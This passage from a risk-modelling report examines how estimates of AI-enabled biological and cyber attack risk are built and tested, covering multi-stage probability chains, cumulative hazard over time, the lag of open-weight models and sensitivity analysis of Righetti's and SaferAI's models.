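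Estimating the overall probability directly does not avoid this mistake. According to the decision-making blog Farnam Street, people start from the probability of a single stage and adjust too little, so they overestimate the chance that a whole series of events will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. An expert asked directly about a five-stage attack may therefore give too high an answer, while one asked for five separate probabilities may give answers whose product is too low.

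*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse of the fallacy, in which listing alternative routes can make an attack seem too likely. Suppose a modeller lists ten ways to carry out an attack and gives each a 10% chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If all ten require a skill that only one attacker in ten has, and anyone with the skill can use any of them, the chance is still 10%.

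Leaving out a necessary stage also raises the estimate. Righetti included operational success partly for this reason, since a laboratory trial doesn't measure the obstacles outside the laboratory. Without that stage, his point values would put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.34% instead of 0.16% at baseline, and at 3.8% instead of 1.14% in the first AI scenario. AI would then appear to multiply the risk by 11 rather than 7, because amateurs are more likely than biologists to fail at the omitted stage.

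Ranges that are too wide can have the same effect, especially in long chains. For a log-normal factor that could be three times too high or too low, the mean is about 25% above the median. With five such factors, the mean of the product is about three times its median, and with ten it is more than nine times. So if an expert divides a task into more steps and cautiously gives each a wide range, the median may fall while the mean rises.

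Those calculations assume that the errors in the estimates are independent, which is a separate matter from whether the stages are independent. An expert who overrates AI at one stage may well overrate it at the others. If the four errors in the first section's invented example always moved together, its 90% interval would run from 0.01 to 9,000 deaths a year instead of 0.3 to 370.

Asking about only the attackers who reach each stage fixes the worst of these structural problems. An interviewer can ask how many of 100 attackers who had already passed the first three stages would pass the fourth, and why those 100 had got so far, rather than what share of all attackers could pass stage four. The modeller can also compare the product with a direct estimate. Righetti's 11 reviewers did this after entering values for each parameter. They saw what the model implied and could give a different final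 answer. Several did, but the model remained a good approximation of their overall views. This only mildly supports the model, because seeing its result probably influenced their final answers.

### Skill as a common cause in the GovAI model

Righetti notes the problem when he borrows error rates from other fields to check his laboratory estimates. If a procedure has 14 difficult steps and people make a mistake at each one 3% of the time, as in one study of surgery, they have a 65% chance of completing it without error, assuming the steps are independent. He points out that this estimate is biased downwards, because a surgeon who has succeeded ten times is probably better than average and so should have a higher chance of succeeding in the eleventh operation.

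He also roughly estimates the chance of operational success by assuming four obstacles, each with a 30% failure rate. That is the highest rate that a standard method for assessing human error gives for unfamiliar, complex tasks. Multiplying the four success rates gives 24%. Suppose instead that half of the attackers fail each obstacle 5% of the time and the other half 55% of the time. The average failure rate is still 30%, but 43% of attackers would pass all four.

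For the same reason, Righetti gave novices who had passed the laboratory stage a higher chance of operational success than his general 20%. If success at the two stages were independent, 20% of the 200,000 graduates who could master the technical task, or 40,000 people, could carry out the whole attack. If everyone able to do the laboratory work could also manage the rest, the number would be 200,000. Righetti writes 50% in his text, which implies 100,000 people, but uses 26% in his calculation, which implies 52,000. He adds that success in the laboratory should raise the estimate only if it reflects ability, because people who succeed mostly by luck are no better than anyone else at the next stage.

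AI changes this selection effect. When technical success among graduates rises from 1% to 11%, 10 of every 11 people who pass are newcomers. If the newcomers have the general 20% success rate at the operational stage and the original group has 50%, the average falls to about 23%. To keep it at 50%, as Righetti's reasoning requires, AI would have to raise the newcomers' rate from 20% to 50%. If the original group's rate is instead 26%, as in his calculation, AI would only have to raise the newcomers' rate to 26%, which makes his assumption that the two effects cancel much easier to accept.

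Splitting people into three groups accounts for another common cause, education, which in this model raises both the ability to attack and the willingness to try. Without the split, a modeller would apply one average intent rate to everyone. Righetti's figures give 2.6 attempts a year among 220 million people, or 0.012 per million. Applied to the 124,000 people who could carry out the attack, that rate gives a 0.03% yearly chance of an epidemic, about a fifth of the grouped result. The pooled model would also show AI increasing the risk 18-fold instead of sevenfold. The grouped model still omits any link between ability and intent within each group.

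### When easier attacks attract more attackers

Righetti tested what happens if AI changes only the graduates' technical success, only their intent rate, or both. The death figures in the table come from his simulations, and the last column is calculated from his point values.

| Change for STEM graduates | Deaths per year | Releases compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 2,000 | – |
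| Technical success rises to 10% | under 10,000 | 2.7 times |
| Intent rises to 1 per million | under 33,000 | 7 times |
| Both | over 100,000 | 65 times |

Together, the two changes add about eight times as many releases as the sum of what each would add alone. This follows from multiplication and would happen even if the changes had unrelated causes. The case is also extreme, because an intent rate of 1 per million is 33 times Righetti's central estimate for graduates and more than three times the top of his interval. At that rate the model predicts a release about every two years, and governments would be unlikely to leave their defences unchanged for long.

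A change in one stage would be more worrying if it caused a change in another. Righetti argues that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. Some historical evidence supports this. Al-Qaeda's leaders were at first sceptical of the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity. But past cases can't show how strong the effect would be.

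His first AI scenario includes a modest version of the effect by doubling the intent rate for the two less expert groups. If intent stayed at baseline, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%, so the doubling accounts for nearly half of the risk AI adds.

One way to make the assumption explicit is to let the intent rate grow as a power of the technical success rate:

new intent rate = old intent rate × (new technical success / old technical success)^k

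A k of 0 means people ignore how easy the attack has become, and a k of 1 means that making success ten times as likely makes them ten times as willing to try. Righetti doubles graduates' intent after an elevenfold rise in their technical success, which corresponds to a k of about 0.3. The table uses his other values for the AI scenario.

| How intent responds | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
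| No response (k = 0) | 0.7% |
| Righetti's doubling for the two less expert groups | 1.1% |
| Square root of the rise in success (k = 0.5), all groups | 1.8% |
| In proportion to success (k = 1), all groups | 5.3% |

Nobody has measured k, and proportional growth is probably too strong, since most people would not want to cause an epidemic however easy it became. But a k of 0.5 is hard to rule out and would more than double the risk compared with no response.

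People also respond to how easy they think an attack is, which may differ from how easy it has become. If publicity about AI doubled intent in the two less expert groups without improving anyone's chance of success, the yearly risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.20%. But people who try because an attack looks easy may give up sooner than those who would have tried anyway. If the extra attackers in Righetti's AI scenario were half as likely to succeed as the rest of their group, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.9%.

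## From yearly risk to cumulative risk as capability spreads

Righetti's results are chances per year, but a government deciding whether to build a vaccine factory needs to know the risk over the decades the factory will run. Adding up the yearly chances works well when the total is small. As the total grows, it increasingly overstates the risk and can pass 100%, because it includes years after the event has already happened.

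Hazard rates correct for this. A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazards in successive years are h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of getting through n years without the event is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

When h is small, 1 − h is almost equal to e^(−h), and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. The chance of at least one event in n years is therefore

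cumulative risk = 1 − e^−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

At the baseline of 0.15% a year, the yearly hazards sum to 3% over 20 years, and the cumulative risk is also about 3%. In the first AI scenario, at 1.05% a year, they sum to 21%, and the cumulative risk is about 19%. The cumulative risk depends only on this sum, so a hazard of 2% every second year and zero in the others gives almost exactly the same 20-year risk as a steady 1%.

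### A hazard that rises as AI spreads

Using 1.05% for all 20 years assumes that every potential attacker gets the new AI systems, and learns to use them, on the first day. New technologies usually reach a few people first, then many, then nearly everyone who wants them, which gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against time. One such curve for the hazard t years from now is

h(t) = 0.15% + 0.90% / (1 + e^−(t − 5))

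The hazard starts near 0.15%, reaches 0.6% in year five and is almost at its ceiling of 1.05% by year ten. The timing is invented, and the ceiling applies only if AI systems cross Righetti's two hypothetical thresholds. The table shows the effect of changing the timing or the ceiling.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of at least one epidemic in 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0.15% throughout | 3.0% |
| 1.05% throughout | 18.9% |
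| Rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, midpoint in year five | 15.2% |
| The same rise, one year later | 14.4% |
| The same rise, five years later | 11.3% |
| Rises to 0.525% (half the ceiling) | 8.3% |
| Rises to 2.1% (twice the ceiling) | 27.6% |
| Rises to 12.75% (top of Righetti's interval) | 85.3% |

A one-year delay replaces one year at 1.05% with one more year at 0.15%, so it lowers the cumulative risk by at most 0.9 percentage points. This is still worth having, because by Righetti's reported figures, a year without the added risk means 12,000 fewer expected deaths. A delay also removes a larger share of the risk over a shorter period. Over the first five years, it lowers the risk from about 1.4% to 1.0%, a reduction of a quarter, compared with a twentieth over 20 years.

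The ceiling affects the 20-year risk far more than delay does. Halving the ceiling reduces that risk as much as a delay of almost nine years would. Righetti's range of ceilings for the AI scenario gives 20-year risks from 3% to 85%. The low end is 3% because the bottom of his interval, 0.15%, equals the starting hazard. If the starting hazard also moves to the matching end of its own interval, the range is 2% to 86%.

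A delay can reduce risk further if defenders use the time to build better defences, which may permanently lower the ceiling on the added hazard. Permanently cutting that hazard by about 7% would reduce the 20-year risk as much as a one-year delay. If defenders used the extra year to halve it, the 20-year risk would fall from 14.4% to 8.9%.

### How quickly capability spreads

Open-weight models are AI systems whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Their developers can't monitor or withdraw private copies, and users can remove many of the safeguards. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones therefore roughly measures how soon a capability becomes available without restrictions.

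In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. If the test instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average would be six months. Both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best closed models. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

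In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released that June, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. On simulated company networks, which require a long attack carried out autonomously, it matched a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The result also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

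That decline might not continue. Two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and its results can't show how soon open models will match them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By October, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was a newer version, GLM-5.3, which was 6-7 months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so this estimate doesn't establish that the gap has widened.

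The lag also grows each day until someone releases a better open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on November 4. K3.1 Pro was still the leading open model on December 3, when it was 93 days behind.

In the S-shaped curve, moving the midpoint by six months changes the 20-year risk by only about 0.4 percentage points. If safeguards work only on closed systems and an equally capable open model appears six months later, the safeguards delay the rise but don't lower the level at which the curve flattens. The surveyed experts' estimate for safeguards excludes this case because it assumes that the most advanced models' weights stay private.

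People who can download a model may lack the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that one recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. On the index the article cites, the best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points lower than the leading system. To use a model of Kimi K3's size, most people would have to rent access from a hosting company, which could monitor or refuse them.

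But renting is getting cheaper. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites an estimate by Mozilla, a non-profit that promotes open models, that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in three years. At a steady rate, the price halved roughly every six months. In AISI's network tests, a long run cost about $85 with the older closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, but it did not get as far.

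Such savings could make a large difference to a criminal gang that attacks thousands of firms, but they matter much less to a lone actor who already has to spend at least $10,000 on laboratory equipment. AISI also warns against applying its measured lag to other capabilities, so help with laboratory work may not spread on the same schedule.

### Why leaders can stay ahead

Cheaper computing and better algorithms also make it less expensive to train a model in the first place. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the relationship as

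performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h converts money into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021.

Falling costs let more people afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and give everyone better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Suppose costs fall tenfold every two years. A capability that takes $1 billion to train today will take $10 million in four years, and a company that still spends $1 billion at that point will be able to train a system that would cost $100 billion today. The largest investors would therefore keep discovering new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and would have some time to warn others and build defences.

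Leading developers' advantage shrinks if performance approaches a natural limit, as it has for reading handwritten digits. They can also lose it by releasing a model's parameters, which lets others use the model without paying to train it. A lead does not by itself protect anyone, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack, even if better ones exist. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use stronger models to find software flaws before attackers do, but warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that better models would not be enough.

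In a model of cumulative risk, the access effect moves a known capability along its S-shaped curve, while the performance effect keeps adding new capabilities, each with its own curve. The hazard might then rise in several steps instead of leveling off at one ceiling. Righetti's second scenario, in which AI also helps discover dangerous viruses, would be one of these steps.

### Sotos's model of civilizational lifetime

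Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, takes the spread of destructive technology to its extreme. He wanted to explain why astronomers have found no signs of other civilizations, and he asks how long one would last if many of its members could destroy it. His model has two parameters. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilization survives for y years is

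C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

and the median survival time is roughly 0.7 / (E × P) years. The product E × P is the hazard, so doubling the number of capable people halves the expected lifetime.

Sotos puts E at about two today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia, who control large nuclear arsenals. To estimate how high biotechnology could raise it, he counted the people who published scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.5 million names, and roughly 180,000 of them appeared on five or more articles. He thinks a few innovations could quickly bring E to 10,000. If P is one in 10 million, the median survival time would be about 700 years, but the chance of collapse would reach 1% in ten years. If E is 180,000 and P stays the same, the median falls to 39 years.

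Growth in E shortens these times considerably. If E grows by a share r each year, a median of M years becomes

ln(1 + r × M) / r

so growth of 2% a year reduces 700 years to 135.

The author counts are a weak basis for E. Someone who publishes on genetic techniques cannot necessarily make a weapon capable of ending civilization, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms. Sotos also makes the strong assumption that the first attack always succeeds completely. An earlier model by Cooper (2013), which Sotos set out to generalise, shows how much this matters. Cooper gave each of ten billion people a one in 10 million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population, and found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average. In Sotos's formula, the same E and P give a median survival time of about six hours. In Cooper's model, humanity dies out only after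 many attacks, and each one presumably also kills about half of the potential attackers.

The formula is more useful for less extreme events. With Righetti's hazards, the median wait for the first lone-actor epidemic is about 460 years at baseline and 66 years in the first AI scenario.

### Does everyone have the same P?

Sotos gives every capable person the same P and keeps it constant over time. Variation over time matters little, because cumulative risk depends only on the total hazard. A bigger problem is that P may change as E grows. In Righetti's first AI scenario, the hazard rises less than the number of capable people, so the average P falls by more than a third. Without the rise in intent he assumes, it would fall by more than half. Multiplying a larger E by the old P would therefore overstate the risk in this model, though it could understate the risk if people acquired the ability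 because they wanted to attack.

Sotos recognises that some people are more dangerous than others, and argues that this makes his survival times a best case. He is right for a fixed group with a known average P, but the effect is negligible when each person's probability of attacking is small. Suppose one person in a million is certain to attack this year and the others never would. The average P is one in a million, so the formula gives civilization a 37% chance of surviving the year, when its real chance is zero. If the dangerous person had only a one in 1,000 chance of attacking, the formula would overstate the chance of survival by less than one in a million.

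The effect reverses when everyone has the same P but nobody knows what it is. Suppose a million people are capable, and P is equally likely to be 1 in a billion or 19 in a billion. The hazard is then either 0.1% or 1.9% a year, with an average of 1%.

| Period | Risk calculated from the average hazard | Average of the two possible risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 20 years | 18.1% | 16.8% |
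| 100 years | 63.2% | 47.3% |

The last column is correct. Cumulative risk can't exceed 100%, so equal increases in the hazard add less and less to it. Over a century, the higher hazard gives a risk of 85% and the lower one 10%, which average well below the 63% that a hazard of 1% would give. The gap arises only because the unknown P stays the same from year to year. If the hazard varied randomly and independently from year to year, using the average hazard would be right.

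Sotos's most extreme result depends on ignoring this uncertainty. If E is one million and P is one in a billion, only one civilization in 10²⁴ survives for 56,000 years under his formula, which could explain why the galaxy seems empty. But if one in a hundred of these civilizations reduced its hazard to zero, at least one in a hundred would survive. Sotos doubts that any defence could last that long, because attackers could keep switching to new methods.

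For Righetti's AI scenario, a log-normal distribution fitted to his interval has a mean hazard of 3.4% a year. Using that mean for 20 years gives a cumulative risk of 50%, while using his central estimate of 1.05% gives 19%. To account for uncertainty in the hazard, a modeller can calculate the 20-year risk for each simulated hazard and then average the results. This gives 33%, so using the mean overstates the cumulative risk and using the central estimate understates it.

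### What quiet years can show

A year without an attack is slightly more likely if the hazard is low, so each such year should shift belief towards a lower hazard. In the example with two possible hazards, the chance of 20 quiet years is 98% if the hazard is 0.1% and 68% if it is 1.9%. After 20 quiet years, the probability of the higher hazard falls from 50% to 41%, and the average hazard falls from 1% to 0.84%. After 100 quiet years, the average would be 0.36%.

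This applies only to the hazard that existed during those years. If new AI systems made attacks seven times as likely, the estimate would rise from 0.84% to 5.9%. The years without attacks would still be evidence about anything that had stayed the same, perhaps including how many people want to attack, but not about how much the new systems help.

Computer security may already be an example. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a surge in disclosures of critical software flaws in October 2026 as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. This is one commentator's judgement, and disclosures are not attacks. But if he is right, the calm of earlier years mainly reflected what weaker systems could do.

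Years without an epidemic are also least informative early on, when few people have the new capability. On the S-shaped curve, the chance of no epidemic in the first three years is 99.4% with a ceiling of 1.05% and 98.1% with a ceiling of 12.75%, so three such years would barely help distinguish the two ceilings. Over ten years, the chances would be 94% and 52%. A decade without an epidemic would be evidence for the lower ceiling, but we would have it only after the capability had spread.

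## Which assumptions drive the result

If the yearly risk in Righetti's first AI scenario stayed constant, the chance of an epidemic over 20 years could be from 3% to 93%, depending on where in his interval that risk lies. Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs cause a spread like this by measuring how much a model's result changes as each input varies.

### Measuring the influence of an input

The simplest method is to move one input from the low end of its interval to the high end, keep the others at their central values, and compare the two results. In Righetti's baseline, moving the biologists' intent rate from 0.03 to 3 per million raises the yearly chance of an epidemic 23-fold. Moving the STEM graduates' rate from 0.003 to 0.3 raises it only 3.3-fold, because graduates contribute much less of the baseline risk.

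In the AI scenario, the ranking reverses. If the intervals stay equally wide relative to their central values, varying the graduates' intent rate changes the result 14-fold, while varying the biologists' changes it only 3.6-fold. The ranking therefore depends on the values at which the modeller fixes the other inputs. The method also leaves out the extra effect of two inputs rising together.

Variance shares take account of all the inputs at once. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add up. A normal distribution's 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so for a log-normal input

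σ = ln(high / low) / 3.29

and the input's share of the uncertainty is its σ² divided by the sum of σ² over all the inputs. Because of the squaring, an input with a hundredfold interval counts four times as much as one with a tenfold interval.

Shapley attribution divides a change in the result among the inputs that caused it, by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could change. In the invented example from the first section, AI tripled technical success and doubled intent, which together added 50 deaths a year. If technical success changes first, it adds 20 deaths and intent then adds 30. If intent changes first, it adds 10 and technical success then adds 40. The averages are 30 for technical success and 20 for intent, or 60% and 40% of the increase.

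SaferAI's comparison of logarithms, which gives 61% and 39% for the same example, is also a Shapley attribution. On a logarithmic scale, each input contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which the inputs change, so averaging over the possible orders doesn't change the result.

### The biologists' part of the GovAI model

Biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the baseline risk. The table applies the variance formula to Righetti's published intervals for this group, treating the six factors as independent log-normals. Righetti did not publish variance shares, so those in the table are new calculations.

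| Factor | 90% interval | High ÷ low | σ² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor count | 40,000 to 400,000 | 10 | 0.49 | 9.5% |
| Technical success | 5% to 50% | 10 | 0.49 | 9.5% |
| Operational success | 40% to 100% | 2.5 | 0.08 | 1.5% |
| Intent rate per million per year | 0.03 to 3 | 100 | 1.96 | 38% |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 4 | 0.18 | 3.4% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | 100 | 1.96 | 38% |

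The log-normal assumption seems to introduce little error here. Multiplying the first four factors gives an interval for biologists' releases per year that is about 300-fold wide, and the interval Righetti publishes, 0.02% to 6%, is equally wide. The ranking also agrees with his statement that his wide intervals come from uncertainty about biologists' radicalization and from the tail of epidemic severity.

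An input's share of the variance depends on how wide an interval the modeller gave it, which may not match the quality of the evidence. Righetti lists severity among his best-supported inputs because the record of natural epidemics is long, yet it ties for the largest share. The chance that a release becomes an epidemic has a share of only 3.4%, even though he lists pathogen viability among his weakest inputs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, both experts and forecasters split into two camps on part of that question, and he gave their answers little weight. Widening his interval for the chance of an epidemic from 10–40% to 2–80% would raise its share to 20%.

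The shares also depend on the scale used to measure deaths. Those in the table describe uncertainty about the logarithm of deaths, or their order of magnitude. The six factors acting separately explain only about 8% of the variance in the number of deaths itself. The other 92% comes from combinations of factors, since the draws with enormous death tolls are mostly those in which several factors are high at once. A modeller who cares about the mean therefore can't attribute the worst outcomes to any single input.

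Adding the other two groups makes the model look more certain. Righetti's interval for releases by all three groups runs from 0.1% to 8% a year, an 80-fold range instead of a 300-fold one. This is probably because his simulation drew each group's values separately, so a very low draw for biologists often came with a higher one for graduates. But all three intent rates rest on the same few historical cases and the same judgement, so if one rate is ten times too high, the others probably are too. Allowing for this would widen the interval towards 300-fold, and intent would account for more of it.

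### How far the reviewers disagreed

In March and April 2025, six specialists and five forecasters reviewed Righetti's draft. He advised them to spend about five hours on it and asked them to estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles of every parameter. They then saw a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and could revise their own.

The reviewers' uncertainty grew with each step in the chain. Righetti reports that their median interval spans about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the risk of an epidemic and three for deaths. The table compares his baseline intervals with the specialists' medians.

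| Baseline estimate | Righetti | Median specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 23,000 to 405,000 (18-fold) | 20,000 to 238,000 (12-fold) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.02% to 1.4% (70-fold) | 0.01% to 1% (100-fold) |
| Deaths per year | 146 to 35,000 (240-fold) | 58 to 237,000 (4,100-fold) |

The specialists were about as certain as Righetti about how many people could carry out an attack, but far less certain about how many would die. By the variance formula, severity accounts for about 70% of the median specialist's uncertainty about yearly deaths and about 40% of Righetti's. Both percentages are rough, because the specialists' medians at each stage may come from different people, and because Righetti's published ranges for epidemic risk and severity should together produce a 530-fold interval for deaths, not a 240-fold one. Using those ranges, severity would account for 54%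 of his uncertainty.

These intervals measure a typical reviewer's uncertainty, not the disagreement between reviewers. For several parameters, some reviewers' intervals did not overlap, and taking medians hides this. For example, if three reviewers give intervals of 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000, the median interval is 10 to 100, a tenfold range. A forecast that gave each reviewer's distribution equal weight would range from about 1.5 to 650. The reviewers had also read Righetti's own estimates before giving theirs, which probably drew their estimates closer to his and to each other's.

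Some of the groups' estimates still differed from his. The median forecaster's range for graduates' intent rate was about three times higher than his. The median specialist put operational success for people without a science degree at 5.5% to 40%, lower than his 10% to 70%.

The specialists differed from Righetti more on the effect of AI than on the baseline. In the first AI scenario, the median specialist expected the number of capable people to rise from 75,000 to 350,000, which is less than fivefold, while Righetti's estimate rose elevenfold. The specialists' estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while his rose sevenfold. Their median estimate of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, which is hard to reconcile with a tripled chance of an epidemic. Taking a separate median for each question can produce mismatches like this, so the deaths figures are a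 poor guide to how much the specialists thought AI would matter.

### What drives the cyber models

Murray and colleagues found that the largest contributor to AI's effect varied across their nine cyber scenarios. They also found no consistent difference in how much AI helped low-skilled and highly skilled attackers.

AI raised the chance of success most for three of the 14 attack tactics, which were initial access, execution (running malicious code) and impact (damaging or locking the victim's data). But the gains varied widely within each of these tactics, so a defender could not assume that AI helps most with initial access, for instance, in a given attack.

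In the ransomware scenario, the baseline ranges are more uncertain for quantities than for probabilities, as are the experts' estimates of AI's effect. If we treat the ranges as independent log-normals and leave out damage per attack, the number of gangs (1 to 40) accounts for about 55% of the variance, attempts per gang (75 to 500) for 14%, and the ten uncertain steps together for 31%. These percentages are again this report's own calculation, and they are rough because the team fitted other distributions.

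The number of actors is the largest source of uncertainty in this calculation because nobody keeps a register of ransomware gangs. It is only a minor source for biologists, whose number can be estimated from the doctorates that universities report awarding.

The ranking also depends on the assumption that the errors at the ten steps are independent. If an estimator who is too optimistic about one step is equally optimistic about the others, the errors no longer partly cancel, and the steps' combined share rises from 31% to 75%. Perfect correlation is an extreme case, but some correlation is likely when the same people estimate every step.

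### Do defence and the spread of capability dominate?

In the calculation for biologists, defence mostly affects operational success and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, which together account for less than 5% of the variance. The spread of capability accounts for none, because Righetti's AI scenarios assume that every potential attacker has unrestricted access from the start. SaferAI's models also assume unrestricted access and unchanging defences. A factor that a modeller holds fixed adds nothing to the variance, however uncertain it is in reality, so these low shares don't show whether defence and the spread of capability matter.

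A fairer test adds two factors to the biologists' chain. The defence factor is the share of today's expected harm that would remain after defences change. The access factor is the share of would-be attackers who can use the relevant AI system without restrictions. The table shows how much of the variance these two factors would account for if both had intervals of the same width.

| 90% interval for each new factor | Share of each | Share of both together |
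|---|---|---|
| 33% to 100% (3-fold) | 2% | 4% |
| 10% to 100% (10-fold) | 8% | 16% |
| 3.3% to 100% (30-fold) | 15% | 29% |
| 1% to 100% (100-fold) | 22% | 43% |
| 0.1% to 100% (1,000-fold) | 32% | 63% |

Each of the two new factors contributes as much to the variance as intent or severity only if its interval is 100-fold wide. For the two new factors together to account for more than half of the variance, each interval would have to be about 200-fold wide.

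Intervals that wide can be reasonable. A defender who cut the chance of success by 40% at each of the nine technical steps in SaferAI's ransomware scenario would reduce the combined success rate about a hundredfold, from 6.4% to 0.06%. Access can vary as much. On the S-shaped curve from the previous section, the share of eventual users who have the capability rises from under 1% to 99% in ten years. Someone estimating the risk in a single future year, without knowing how far the capability will have spread by then, could reasonably use a hundredfold range. A developer's choice between guarding a particular AI system closely and publishing its weights might matter just as much.

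The evidence so far supports narrower ranges. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought a full package of safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI, a tenfold reduction. Righetti's comparison cases for operational success run from 6% to 78%, a 13-fold range. Using that range for biologists, instead of his 40% to 100%, would raise the factor's share from 1.5% to 11%, still far below the share for intent. Attackers can also move to weaker targets, so a hundredfold improvement in defences in one place may reduce total harm by much less.

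Uncertainty about access also shrinks over longer periods. Suppose the midpoint of the S-shaped curve could fall anywhere between year 1 and year 15. Averaged over 20 years, the share of eventual users with access would range from 93% for the earliest midpoint to 25% for the latest, less than a fourfold difference. A factor with that range would account for only about 3% of the variance in the biologists' chain.

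Access affects only part of the risk. In the first AI scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1.14% if everyone has access. If only 1% of potential attackers had it and the rest stayed at baseline, the chance would be 0.17%, so a hundredfold cut in access reduces the risk less than sevenfold. Defences such as customer screening can reduce the risk below the baseline, because they can also stop attackers who don't use AI.

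For lone-actor biological attacks, the available evidence suggests that intent and severity are larger sources of uncertainty than defence and the spread of capability. With tenfold intervals, defence and the spread of capability would account for 16% of the variance, and intent and severity for 64%. They could still be the largest uncertainties in a narrower estimate, such as how much risk one AI system adds in a given year. They might also be the largest for cyberattacks, where defences act at many steps and change quickly, but models with fixed defences can't be used to test this.

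### Level, uncertainty and the effect of AI

The table ranks the factors in Righetti's model by how much uncertainty each adds to the risk estimate, how much each keeps the estimate low, and how much AI changes the estimate through each. The top factor may differ across the three rankings.

| Factor | Keeping the estimate low | Making it uncertain | Change due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor count | – | 9.5% | 0% |
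| Technical success | 9% | 9.5% | 75% |
| Operational success | 2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Intent rate | 81% | 38% | 25% |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 9% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Deaths per epidemic | – | 38% | 0% |

The first column of percentages starts from the 150,000 biologists and shows how much each later factor reduces that number, on a logarithmic scale, before an epidemic begins. Technical success removes four people in five, while the intent rate leaves only about one in 3.3 million each year. Lone-actor epidemics are rare in this model mainly because almost nobody tries to start one. The column has no entries for the number of actors, which is the starting point, or for deaths, which come after the epidemic begins. The next column repeats the variance shares.

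The last column gives each change's Shapley share of the increase in the yearly chance of an epidemic, from 0.16% to 1.14% across all three groups. The graduates' improved technical success accounts for 48% of the increase, the improvement among people without a science degree for 14%, and the biologists' improvement for 12%. The doubling of intent in the two less expert groups accounts for the remaining 25%. Its contribution depends heavily on the order of the changes, and ranges from 4% of the increase if intent doubles before AI has made anyone more capable to 46% if it doubles afterwards.

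The zeros in the last column partly reflect what Righetti chose to change. Although AI could affect operational success, he left it unchanged because he expected two effects to cancel out. In his second scenario, AI also helps discover dangerous viruses and quadruples the average death toll. Severity then accounts for about 37% of the increase in expected deaths, measured on a logarithmic scale.

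Severity is the clearest example of why the rankings differ. If every epidemic killed a tenth as many people as Righetti assumes, expected deaths would fall by 90% both with and without AI. AI would still multiply the risk by seven, but it would add 1,200 deaths a year instead of 12,000. Whether AI makes attacks several times likelier therefore depends mainly on technical success and on how would-be attackers respond to it, while the number of deaths AI would add also depends on intent and severity.

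Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected deaths, whatever its share of the uncertainty. Operational success contributes less than 2% of the variance in the biologists' chain, but halving it would prevent as many deaths as halving the intent rate. None of the three rankings therefore shows the best place to intervene.

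## Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Sensitivity analysis assumes that a model's inputs have some basis. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) deny this for estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates because nobody can justify them. They write mainly about people losing control of advanced AI, but much of their argument is also relevant to models of misuse.

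### No precedent, no theory and no way to check

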